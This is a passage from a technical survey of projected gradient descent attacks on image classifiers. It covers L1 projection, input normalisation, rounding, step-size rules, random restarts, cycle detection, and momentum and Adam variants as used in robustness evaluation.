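The pixel range matters most in L1 because the radius is much larger, at 12 for CIFAR-10 compared with 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the L1 ball and then clipping to the pixel range never gives a point further from the original in L1 distance than the exact projection, and that under fairly weak conditions the point is strictly closer. This makes parts of the allowed set near its surface hard to reach.

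The size of this effect depends on how many pixel values change in one step. Croce and Hein simulated single steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the shortcut landed far inside it. SLIDE, an L1 version of PGD that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, used the shortcut and changed 31 values per step on CIFAR-10.

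Croce and Hein then ran several L1 attacks on two real CIFAR-10 classifiers with each kind of projection. The exact projection improved both the loss and the success rate in almost every case, slightly for SLIDE and another older attack, and much more for their own attack, L1-APGD.

With 100 iterations and ε = 12, L1-APGD also reduced robust accuracy more than SLIDE on 11 of 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. SLIDE did better by 8.1 points on the twelfth, a defence known for misleading gradients. These margins overstate the value of the projection, because L1-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes. It also spends the first 60% of its iterations in larger balls, with radii 3ε and then 2ε, before projecting onto the ball of radius ε. L1-APGD took only slightly longer to run, at about 27 seconds for 1,000 images compared with about 25 for SLIDE.

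The pixel range also changes the best L1 step. Instead of changing only one pixel value, the steepest step pushes the value with the largest gradient entry to the edge of the range, then moves on to the next largest, until it has used up ε. On random images each value can move half a unit on average, and Croce and Hein calculate that such a step changes about 25 values. This gives some theoretical support to SLIDE, which changes several dozen values at once. Fixing that number is still a compromise, since the default was best on eight of the 12 models when they tried five settings.

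### Normalised inputs

For many networks, the software takes pixel values between 0 and 1, subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation before passing them to the network. With the usual standard deviation of 0.229 for ImageNet's red channel, a pixel change of 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 becomes a change of 0.0314/0.229 ≈ 0.137 in the network's input.

An attack on normalised inputs must convert ε, α and the limits of the valid range to normalised units. If ε is left at 8/255, the red values can change by only 0.0314 × 0.229 ≈ 0.0072, which is less than two brightness steps. The published result then comes from an attack with less than a quarter of the stated radius, and the model looks far more robust than it is.

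Forgetting to convert the pixel range to normalised units makes the attack look stronger than it is. With a channel mean of 0.485, valid red values run from about −2.12 to 2.25 after normalisation. Clipping them to [0,1] would raise every red value below the mean to the mean, a change often far larger than ε, and the evaluation would count the resulting errors as successes for the attack.

In L-infinity, a separate ε for each channel repairs the first mistake. In L2 and L1, no single ε can do so exactly if the channels have different standard deviations, because a ball in normalised units is stretched in pixel units. It is safer to make normalisation the first layer of the model and run the attack on unnormalised pixels. Backpropagation through this layer then gives the gradient in pixel units. This setup is also closer to a deployed system, which *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*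 (2019) describes as a classifier together with its normaliser.

Such mistakes are easy to miss because the code runs without errors and produces a plausible number. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists the correctness and consistency of attack implementations as one of three areas where robustness tests have lacked standards.

### Rounding to whole brightness steps

If the attacker has to supply an ordinary image file, saving the image rounds its pixel values to whole brightness levels after the last projection. This rounding can undo the attack or push the perturbation outside the epsilon ball.

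For L-infinity with ε = 8/255, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/255 keeps the image inside the ball. The original values are multiples of 1/255, so a coordinate at the edge of the ball has moved by exactly 8/255 and rounding leaves it there. Rounding moves coordinates inside the ball by at most half of 1/255 and can't push them past the edge. If an attack starts at the original image and takes steps of 2/255, its values are always multiples of 1/255, so rounding changes nothing. With ε = 0.031, the limit is about 7.9/255, and rounding moves coordinates at the edge to 8/255 from their original values, just outside the ball.

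Rounding erases small L2 perturbations more easily. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2.3 brightness steps. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, the same length changes each value by about a third of a step, so rounding to the nearest step would erase it completely. Real perturbations are less even, so some of the change survives.

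Experiments fit this arithmetic. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding made almost no difference when the changes to the image were large. When they were small, rounding sometimes returned the image to its true class, especially after attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes. An L2 version of PGD was among the attacks that succeeded without rounding but failed with it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1 but matters for much smaller changes. It counts an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fools the model.

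The attacker can also choose the whole numbers more carefully. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* restores the quality lost in rounding with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the loss gradient to decide how to round each value. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) considers at least the whole numbers just below and just above each unrounded change. Even two options per value give $2^n$ possible images for $n$ values, which is too many to try them all. After rounding by any method, the tester should check the prediction and the norm again.

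### What clipping discards

Projection also discards information that the next step could have used. With ε = 0.1, L-infinity clipping reduces proposed changes of 0.11 and 0.50 to 0.1, so the difference between them is lost. L2 projection preserves the ratios between coordinates and loses only the length. L1 projection sets any coordinate with magnitude below the threshold to zero, and the next step starts from there.

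In L-infinity, signed steps lose less through clipping, because the sign function has already thrown away the sizes of the gradient entries. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether clipping is the reason that raw gradients, without the sign function, do badly in this norm. Their variant stores an unclipped perturbation $u$ and clips a copy of it whenever it needs a gradient:

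$$u^{t+1} = u^t + \alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x + \mathrm{clip}(u^t)),\, y\big)$$

Another method keeps the unclipped perturbation between steps and returns a clipped copy. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two coordinates of the perturbation start at zero, then change by +0.25 and +0.11 in the first step and by −0.04 each in the second. Ordinary clipping puts both at 0.10 after the first step and at 0.06 after the second. If the unclipped values are kept, they are 0.25 and 0.11 after the first step and 0.21 and 0.07 after the second, so the clipped copy ends at 0.10 and 0.07. The drawback is that a coordinate far beyond the boundary needs many opposing steps before its clipped value changes.

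The comparison of the three methods used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. The boundary share in the table is the percentage of coordinates that have changed by the full ε.

| | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, signed steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.84% | 43.19% |
| Robust accuracy, raw gradient | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.98% | 44.54% |
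| Robust accuracy, raw gradient with unclipped copy | 55.65% | 45.14% | 43.40% | 42.88% |
| Boundary share, signed steps | 31.7% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Boundary share, raw gradient | 24.2% | 47.8% | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| Boundary share, raw gradient with unclipped copy | 34.5% | 60.1% | 67.0% | 70.6% |

The attack that uses raw gradients does well at first and then falls behind. Many coordinates have small gradient entries, so their perturbations stay near zero, while the signed step moves them as far as the rest. The signed attack used a random start and the other two started at the original image, but this difference hardly matters after seven steps. In a separate test, changing the start changed each result by less than 0.2 points.

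The unclipped variant has fewer coordinates at the boundary than the signed attack but finds more errors, so an attack with more coordinates there is not necessarily stronger. Yang and colleagues attribute the success of signed steps to larger changes in the perturbation. They prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, that a larger change raises the upper limit on what one step can gain. But a higher limit does not guarantee a larger gain, and their measurements fit the explanation poorly. At step 7, the raw-gradient attack moved the average coordinate by 0.0048 and the signed attack by 0.0032, yet the raw-gradient attack was still weaker.

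The gain from the unclipped copy is consistent but small. Yang and colleagues report 19 seven-step comparisons across different models and radii on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The variant lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 1.15 percentage points more than signed PGD did, with a median of 0.33. On the four CIFAR-10 models, the average gain was 0.15 points at ε = 8/255 and 0.45 at 16/255. Raw gradients with ordinary clipping were weaker than signed steps in 15 of the 19 comparisons, by as much as 4.92 points, so the unclipped copy mostly corrects the weakness of the raw-gradient method.

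The variant's advantage over signed steps also shrinks as the number of steps grows. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step APGD attack with their own, robust accuracy fell by only 0 to 0.33 points across 11 models, so the variant adds very little to a thorough evaluation. It helps more when an attacker makes the images on one model and uses them against another. In those tests, it raised the success rate by 3.5 to 14 points on ordinary target models and by 0.6 to 5.6 points on adversarially trained ones.

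*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* keeps the clipping but multiplies the raw gradient by a factor that a small network chooses for each image and each step. It reports higher success rates than signed attacks. Yang and colleagues tuned one step size for a whole test, so the two results are compatible if raw gradients need finer control of their length than a single step size gives, which may be the case. To find that step size, Yang and colleagues searched between 0.2ε and 2ε for signed steps, but they had to try values from 1 to at least 30,000 for raw gradients because the gradient with respect to the image is so small.

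## Fixed step sizes, number of steps and random restarts

Besides the norm and the radius ε, plain PGD has three settings: the step size α, which stays fixed throughout the run, the number of steps $N$, and the number of starting points. The attack can travel no further than α times $N$, so changing one usually means reconsidering the other.

### How far the steps can reach

In the L-infinity norm, each step changes a pixel value by at most $\alpha$, and clipping can only shorten the move. $N$ steps therefore change a value by at most $\alpha N$, and they reach that maximum only if the sign of its gradient entry never changes. An attack that starts at the original image needs $\alpha N \ge \epsilon$ to reach the edge of the ball. From a random start, a value may begin at one edge when the best point lies at the other, and crossing the whole interval requires $\alpha N \ge 2\epsilon$.

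Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST classifier with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. These steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is more than ε but less than the 0.6 width of a mid-grey pixel's allowed interval. A mid-grey pixel that starts in the lowest third of its interval therefore can't reach the top of it. This hardly matters on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.3, and 30 steps are enough to cross it.

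"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" trains its CIFAR-10 model against an attack of 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, at ε = 8. These steps can move a pixel value by at most 14 levels, but the ball is 16 levels wide, so the one in eight values that start within 2 levels of a given edge cannot reach the opposite one. Raising the number of steps to 20, which extends the reach to 40 levels, lowered measured accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The longer reach probably explains only part of the drop, since 7 steps already let most values cross the ball. The extra steps also let the attack change direction 13 more times.

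For their tests at other radii and in the L2 norm, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. In general, the step size for $N$ steps is $\alpha = 2.5\epsilon/N$. The steps total 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the ball from any starting point and leaves 0.5ε for moving along its surface.

### Rules for the step size

Another common choice is α = ε/4, whatever the number of steps. This equals 2.5ε/$N$ at ten steps and is larger in longer runs, by a factor of ten at 100 steps.

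In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues give a rule for choosing the step size under the L2 norm. With some standard step sizes, their attacks never reached the boundary of the ε-ball, so the perturbations were much smaller than ε allowed. They therefore model the attack as a random walk. If $N$ steps of length α point in independent random directions, the expected squared distance from the start is $\alpha^2 N$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon^2$ gives $\alpha = \epsilon/\sqrt{N}$, and they use twice this value in practice.

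For ε = 0.5 and $N$ = 100, the rules give the following values. The last two columns ignore the projection.

| Rule | Step size | Distance if every step points the same way | Typical distance if directions are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5ε/$N$ | 0.0125 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| ε/√$N$ | 0.05 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2ε/√$N$ | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| ε/4 | 0.125 | 12.5 | 1.25 |

The smallest step in the table is a tenth of the largest. With a step size of 2.5ε/$N$, the attack reaches the boundary only if successive gradients point in largely the same direction, while the random-walk rule assumes that their directions are unrelated. Godfrey and colleagues consider that assumption almost certainly false and use it only as a rough guide. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases.

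Their L-infinity version divides the step by a further factor, about 4.36 for ImageNet images, because the largest of many random changes is much bigger than a typical one. The rule therefore ensures only that at least one pixel value reaches the edge. In a random walk with the doubled step, a typical value would move by about 0.46ε. Their projection reduces this movement further, because when one value goes past ε, it rescales the whole perturbation instead of clipping that value, which moves all the others back towards the original.

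In experiments with long runs, steps larger than 2.5ε/$N$ have mostly worked better. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 150 iterations and the best of ten random starts. A step of ε/4 was best or nearly best in L2, while ε/10 did best on average in L-infinity and ε/2 in L1. For 150 iterations, the 2.5ε/$N$ rule gives ε/60, which is one-sixth of the L-infinity step and one-fifteenth of the L2 step.

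The best step size also depends on the model. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 8/255, *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports a stronger attack with steps of 0.01, about a third of ε, than with 0.007. *ME-Net* (2019) reports the reverse trend for two other CIFAR-10 defences, where a 100-step attack grew stronger as the step shrank towards 2/255 (about 0.008). Both results are consistent with a best step of roughly a quarter to a third of ε, but neither gives a reason to expect the same value on a new model.

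*WITCHcraft* (2019) shows that tuning the fixed step size alone makes PGD stronger than with Mądry and colleagues' settings. The paper's own attack draws the step size at random. In 40-step attacks on their CIFAR-10 model, random step sizes did at least as well as fixed ones except when the step sizes were very small, and worked best with an average of 3 brightness levels. On their MNIST model, random step sizes beat every fixed size tested.

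### When the steps are too small

A PGD run can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too few or too small to move the input far enough. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) ran into this problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* when attacking network-security classifiers. One of their datasets, UNSW-NB15, describes each record of network traffic with 43 numbers, and a small neural network labels the record as normal or malicious. They scaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then attacked the neural network at ten radii from 0 to 0.30. Their score is the neural network's accuracy averaged over these radii, so a higher score means a weaker attack.

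In an earlier study they had used ten PGD steps of 0.01, and PGD had done less damage than FGSM. They then kept the ten steps and varied the step size:

| Attack | Reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM between α = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the same interval in which its reach passes the largest radius, 0.30. With α = 0.01, its reach is smaller than six of the nine nonzero radii. The smallest step barely lowered the network's accuracy from the 0.774 measured on unchanged records, though that figure may come from a different sample. These are single runs, so the small difference between the last two rows may be noise.

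Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the anomaly to the projection, which they think cancels the progress of small steps on normalised tables. The more likely cause is that the steps cover too little distance, since ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not the ε = 0.30 that the paper equates them with. Clipping does not keep a feature from the edge of the ball, because it puts any feature that overshoots exactly on the edge, where FGSM would have put it. Steps that add up to less than ε would weaken an attack on images too.

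One recommendation for future work is to set the step size α to ε/N, where ε is the radius of the ball and N is the number of steps. Starting from the original input, N steps of this size just reach the edge of the ball if the gradient's signs never change, but fall short if they do, so 2.5ε/N is safer.

### When a fixed step goes in circles

Larger steps let the attack travel far enough, but they can prevent it from settling on the best point. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the loss is $-(\delta_1 - 0.3)^2 - 4(\delta_2 - 0.03)^2$, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and the attack reached (0.10, 0.04) after three steps. The gradient there is (0.40, −0.08), so the fourth step leads to (0.14, 0.00), which clipping changes to (0.10, 0.00). The gradient at that point is (0.40, 0.24), so the fifth step, after clipping, leads back to (0.10, 0.04).

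From then on the attack alternates between these two points, with losses of −0.0404 and −0.0436. It never reaches the best allowed point, (0.10, 0.03), where the loss is −0.0400. An attack that returns its last point would do worse with four steps than with three, which is another reason to store the best point visited.

Halving the step at (0.10, 0.04) would not help, because the second coordinate would then alternate between 0.04 and 0.02, which are equally far from 0.03 and give the same loss. A step of 0.01 would land on the best point, but only because 0.03 is a multiple of 0.01. In general, a signed attack with a fixed step α eventually oscillates within about α of the best value in such a coordinate. This matters to the attacker only when the gap in loss determines whether the model misclassifies the input.

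Once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same cycle forever, because each point determines the next. If the model is deterministic, the same image always gives the same gradient, and with a fixed α and no memory of earlier steps, that gradient always gives the same move. Some repeat is inevitable because the attack can reach only finitely many points. For example, if it starts at the original image with α = ε/4 and never meets the limits of the pixel range, each pixel value has only nine possible positions, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. A CIFAR-10 image then has $9^{3072}$ possible perturbations. That number has more than 2,900 digits, so counting alone does not explain why repeats appear after a few dozen steps.

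The geometry of the ball gives a better explanation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that cycles form on the boundary when the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the ball. Many values then stay at their limits while others jump back and forth. In one CIFAR-10 run that had settled into a cycle of two points, the cosine similarity between successive signed gradients was about 0.7. For vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, this similarity is $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the share of signs that differ, so about 15% of the signs flipped at every step. The other 85% of the values must have been at a limit, or they would have kept moving.

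Doldo and colleagues saw no cycles in the interior of the ball. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

### Stopping at the first repeat

Once an attack revisits a perturbation, the rest of the run is useless. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of each perturbation and stop the run when a hash recurs. Their faster version multiplies the perturbation by a fixed random vector and hashes the result, so that little data has to leave the graphics processor. Two different perturbations could share a hash and end a run too early, but the test results showed no sign of this.

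The test covered 12 models from RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers built to resist attack. Each run started at the original image and took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, with ε = 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets. For all 12 models, robust accuracy was the same with and without the early stop.

| Dataset | Models | Iterations saved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one, 90–92% for the other four |
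| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two, about 96% for the other two |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |

The comparison attack already stopped at its first success, so all the savings come from images on which neither version succeeded. On eight of the models, the median run on such an image ended after 33 to 88 steps instead of 1,000. On the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no savings, the median run used all 1,000 steps without a repeat, and checking for repeats made the attack take at most about 2% longer. On the other models, running times fell roughly in line with the number of steps.

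A repeated iterate does not rule out success from other starting points or with other attacks. Even with 1,000 steps, fixed-step PGD gave robust accuracies up to 7 percentage points away from RobustBench's figures on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench uses a stronger set of attacks. The difference was at most 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 1 point for all but one of the ImageNet models. Stopping when an iterate repeats also requires a deterministic model and a constant step size, so the method does not apply directly to APGD, which uses momentum and changes its step size.

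### How many steps an attack needs

Most of Doldo and colleagues' successful attacks took few steps. The median was 3 for 11 of the 12 models and 2 for the other, and the averages ranged from about 3 to 8. Three steps of ε/4 from the original image change no pixel value by more than 0.75ε, so at least half of the vulnerable images had an adversarial example well inside the ball. An attacker who wants a few successes can stop early, but someone measuring robust accuracy has more reason to continue, because a minority of images become adversarial only after hundreds or thousands of steps, and each one lowers the measured accuracy.

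One common check is whether the loss has stopped rising. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the full path of 20-step attacks on three versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was trained ordinarily and the other two were trained against attacks at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per model, using a single random start for each image and steps of ε/4. In all three models, average loss rose and then levelled off before step 20.

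A loss curve that levels off does not show that the attack has found the best point, because an attack that alternates between two points also produces a level curve. The height of the curve is also a limited measure of robustness in general. Durgule notes that the two adversarially trained models ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at ε = 0.2. The losses came from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The experiment therefore shows that a result at one radius does not predict the result at another, and is weaker evidence that loss curves are misleading.

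Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the models best. Most images fooled the ordinary model after one step. The model trained at ε = 0.1 failed at steps throughout the run, while many images survived all 20 steps on the model trained at ε = 0.2. The last two models can't differ much at this radius, though, since about 85% of correctly classified images survive on one and 89% on the other (robust accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy).

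At the start of the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 (about 41°) for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 (about 79°) for the model trained at ε = 0.2. One step of ε/4 therefore turned the second model's gradient almost at right angles. A step that is short for one model can be long for another, even with the same architecture, dataset and radius.

### What random restarts add

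A restart gives the attack another chance to avoid a poor local maximum. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks from 100,000 random points around each of ten images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They continued each run until the loss levelled off. For each image and network, the final losses lay close together, with no outliers.

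The end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were near 90°. On the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the attack seems to find many separate local maxima with similar loss. The conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD is based on this evidence, but ten images are a small sample, and the runs could all have missed a rare higher maximum.

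Similar losses do not make restarts useless. On the adversarially trained MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

With 40 steps, using 20 random starts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, twice as much as going from 40 to 100 steps with one start. The 20 starts required 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 100 for the single 100-step run. Using 20 starts and 100 steps together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points.

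The two findings fit together because robust accuracy depends on whether *any* run succeeds. If an attack from one random start succeeds on a vulnerable image with probability $p$, then at least one of $R$ independent starts succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^R$. For $p$ = 0.05, that is 5% with one start and 64% with twenty. When an image's loss peaks lie near the decision boundary, some runs can succeed and others fail even if their final losses are nearly the same. If $p$ is close to 0 or 1, extra starts change almost nothing.

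On CIFAR-10, extra steps and restarts have usually lowered robust accuracy only slightly. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a drop of around 0.2% when the number of starts rose from 5 to 20, and *MemLoss* (2025) calls the effect of extra steps or restarts on its adversarially trained model nominal. Doldo and colleagues had the attack jump to a new random point after each repeat, with a limit of 500 iterations per image, and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points across seven CIFAR models. On one of these models, jumping took 14 times as many iterations on the images where the attack never succeeded, and it lowered robust accuracy by 0.27 points.

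*ME-Net* reports a larger effect from random restarts, of a few percent. Its defence randomly masks parts of the image, so each restart changes the mask as well as the starting point, and some of the extra successes may come from the new mask.

Restarts matter less for comparing models than for measuring how robust a single model is. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three starts per image raised attack success rates against several vision models but did not change the comparison between two types of attention. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranks 20 image encoders by its own measure, computed from 10-step attacks. The rankings with one start and with five starts had a correlation above 0.97.

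In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues used only one random start each time an image came up. Each image comes up many times during training, so it is attacked from many starting points.

### What convergence theory proves

Proofs that PGD converges cover simpler attacks than the ones people run, mainly because a neural network's loss is not concave in the input. *Adapting Step-size* (2023) analyzes an attack with momentum and a separate step size for each coordinate, assuming a concave loss with bounded gradients.

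Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, drop concavity but restrict the network. Theirs has one hidden layer of $m$ smooth units, a single output and a squared-error loss, and its weights are random, as they are before training. The attack starts at a random point in an L2 ball and adds the true gradient times a constant η. Given a wide enough network, a small enough ε and a small enough η, they prove that with high probability:

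- the attack arrives within $O(\eta^{-2})$ iterations at a point on the surface of the ball
- this point lies within distance $O(\eta^{1/2})$ of a local maximum of the loss.

Halving η therefore quadruples the bound on the number of iterations and shrinks the guaranteed distance by only about 30%. To converge to the maximum itself, the attack must reduce its step size towards zero. For instance, if the step is proportional to $1/s$ after $s$ further iterations, the squared distance falls at least as fast as $1/s$.

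The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball and that the surface has no saddle points where the attack could get stuck. This agrees with the common observation that PGD ends on the boundary. However, the required width grows as $d^{5/2}$, which for a CIFAR-10 image is about 520 million hidden units if the unknown constant is 1. The theorem also guarantees only a local maximum, which may not be an adversarial example.

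The usual L-infinity attack differs again because it takes signed steps. *Adversarial flows* (2024) cites several convergence analyses of signed gradient descent as a general optimisation method, without projection. The two-coordinate example shows that signed steps of a fixed size are not guaranteed to converge to a maximum, even when the loss is concave. An attack that multiplied the true gradient by the same constant, 0.04, would converge to the maximum in that example. The first coordinate would reach its limit after five steps, and the second would get 32% closer to 0.03 with each step.

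## Momentum, Adam and automatically chosen step sizes

A fixed signed step depends only on the current gradient, so it stays the same whether the attack is making progress or jumping back and forth. The optimisers that train neural networks store information from earlier gradients, and an attacker can use one inside PGD. Each iteration then has two parts:

$$s^t = \text{the optimiser's step, computed from } g^0, \dots, g^t, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi(x^t + s^t)$$

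Here $g^t$ is the gradient at $x^t$. In code, the optimiser updates the perturbation instead of the network's weights, and the loss is negated because training optimisers minimise. The projection then changes the perturbation but not the optimiser's stored state, which can cause problems at the edge of the ball.

### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replace the current gradient with a running sum $m$ of past gradients:

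$$m^{t+1} = \mu\, m^t + \frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose their influence, and μ = 0 gives the basic iterative method. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm puts all the gradients on the same scale. Without this normalization, one very large gradient could dominate the sum for many steps. For an L2 ball, the step is $\alpha\, m^{t+1}/\|m^{t+1}\|_2$.

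Dong and colleagues start at the original image and set α = ε/$N$, so the attack can't leave the L-infinity ball. Larger steps can take it outside, and the stored momentum may then keep pushing outward after the projection. Suppose μ = 0.9 and a pixel's gradient adds 1 to the momentum sum in each of five steps, which takes the pixel to the upper edge of the ball. The sum is then 4.10. If the gradient now reverses and subtracts 1 per step, the sum falls to 2.69, 1.42, 0.28 and −0.75. The pixel stays at the edge for three steps and moves inward on the fourth, whereas plain PGD would move it inward on the first. Clearing the momentum of any pixel value at its limit would remove the delay.

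Momentum alone does not stop the cycle in the earlier two-coordinate example, where the loss is $-(\delta_1 - 0.3)^2 - 4(\delta_2 - 0.03)^2$, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. In plain PGD, the second coordinate alternates between 0.04 and 0.00. With μ = 1 and the normalised gradients above, the second coordinate's first six values are 0.04, 0.08, 0.04, 0.00, −0.04 and 0.00. The swings are wider because the accumulated gradient takes time to change sign, and every step still has length α. Momentum is more useful when successive gradients vary around a steady direction.

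Conjugate-gradient methods also add the previous direction to the current gradient, but they compute its weight anew at every step. One common version is

$$d^t = g^t + b_t\, d^{t-1}, \qquad b_t = \frac{g^t \cdot (g^t - g^{t-1})}{\|g^{t-1}\|_2^2}$$

If two successive gradients are identical, $b_t = 0$ and the method discards the old direction. If they are perpendicular and equally long, $b_t = 1$. The theory behind this formula requires each step to end at the highest point along its line, and PGD violates this requirement because it uses preset steps and projection. If the first step overshoots and the gradient exactly reverses, $b_t = 2$ and the new direction is $-g^t$, which lowers the loss. An attack that uses the formula therefore needs a safeguard, such as dropping the old direction whenever $g^t \cdot d^t$ is negative.

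### Adam

Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, stores two running averages for every coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square. With $g$ for the newest gradient and $t$ for the number of gradients so far, the update is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2$$

$$\hat m = \frac{m}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad s = \alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + 10^{-8}}$$

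The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. All the operations apply to each coordinate separately. Both averages start at zero, and the divisions in the second line correct for that.

At the first step, the corrections give $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so

$$s = \alpha\, \frac{g}{|g| + 10^{-8}} \approx \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Adam's first step is therefore almost exactly the signed step of plain PGD, except where a gradient entry is around $10^{-8}$ or smaller. An entry of $10^{-8}$ produces a step of only α/2, and much smaller ones hardly move the pixel. Gradients can be this small when a model is very confident, so the constant in Adam's denominator, which rarely matters in training, can weaken an attack.

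Adam and the signed attack differ from the second step on. If a coordinate's gradient has the same sign and size at every step, Adam continues to move the coordinate by α. If the gradient alternates between two values of equal size and opposite sign, the signed attack jumps back and forth, but in Adam these values nearly cancel in the average $\hat m$, and the steps eventually shrink to about 5% of α.

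In the two-coordinate example with α = 0.04, Adam's second coordinate takes the values 0.040, 0.056, 0.049, 0.034 and 0.020. The first step overshoots the best value of 0.03, and momentum carries the second step further in the wrong direction. The next three steps are shorter, between 0.007 and 0.015, and move the coordinate back toward 0.03, but the last of them overshoots it again.

Adam's scaling suits the L-infinity ball, where the signed step is the best first step. The best first steps in the L2 and L1 balls are different, so an attack using Adam there starts in a worse direction than plain PGD. Adam also has the same problem as momentum at the edge of the ball, because clipping a pixel doesn't reset the averages Adam stores for it.

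In *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack*, Wu, Gazo and colleagues (2019) suggest speeding up PGD with momentum, Adam or a related optimiser called RMSprop. Their own attack, which won a competition for targeted attacks, changes the step size instead.

### Steps that shrink

If a fixed step size makes the attack cycle, the simplest remedy is to shrink the step on a schedule, but the steps must still add up to enough distance to cross the ball. The L-infinity ball is 2ε wide. If step $t$ has length $(\epsilon/4)/\sqrt{t}$, 100 steps add up to about 4.6ε, which is enough to cross the ball and turn back. With $(\epsilon/4)/t$, they add up to only 1.3ε, too little to get from one edge to the other.

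Whether the steps must shrink depends on the curvature of the loss. The two-coordinate loss is concave, with a single peak that a fixed signed step keeps jumping over. A convex loss curves upward, so its maximum over the ball lies on the boundary, where the projection stops the attack. *Projected Subgradient Ascent for Convex Maximization* (2025) states that projected methods need vanishing steps to maximise a concave function but not a convex one. It also proves that, for a linear loss, one step along the gradient followed by one projection gets arbitrarily close to a maximiser if the step is long enough. In an L-infinity ball, clipping such a step moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to its limit, as FGSM does. A network's loss is generally neither concave nor convex, so no step-size schedule is right for every image.

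Wu and colleagues set the step from the model's current output. Their attack is targeted, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the target class, capped at 0.5:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max} - (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\,\frac{p}{0.5}$$

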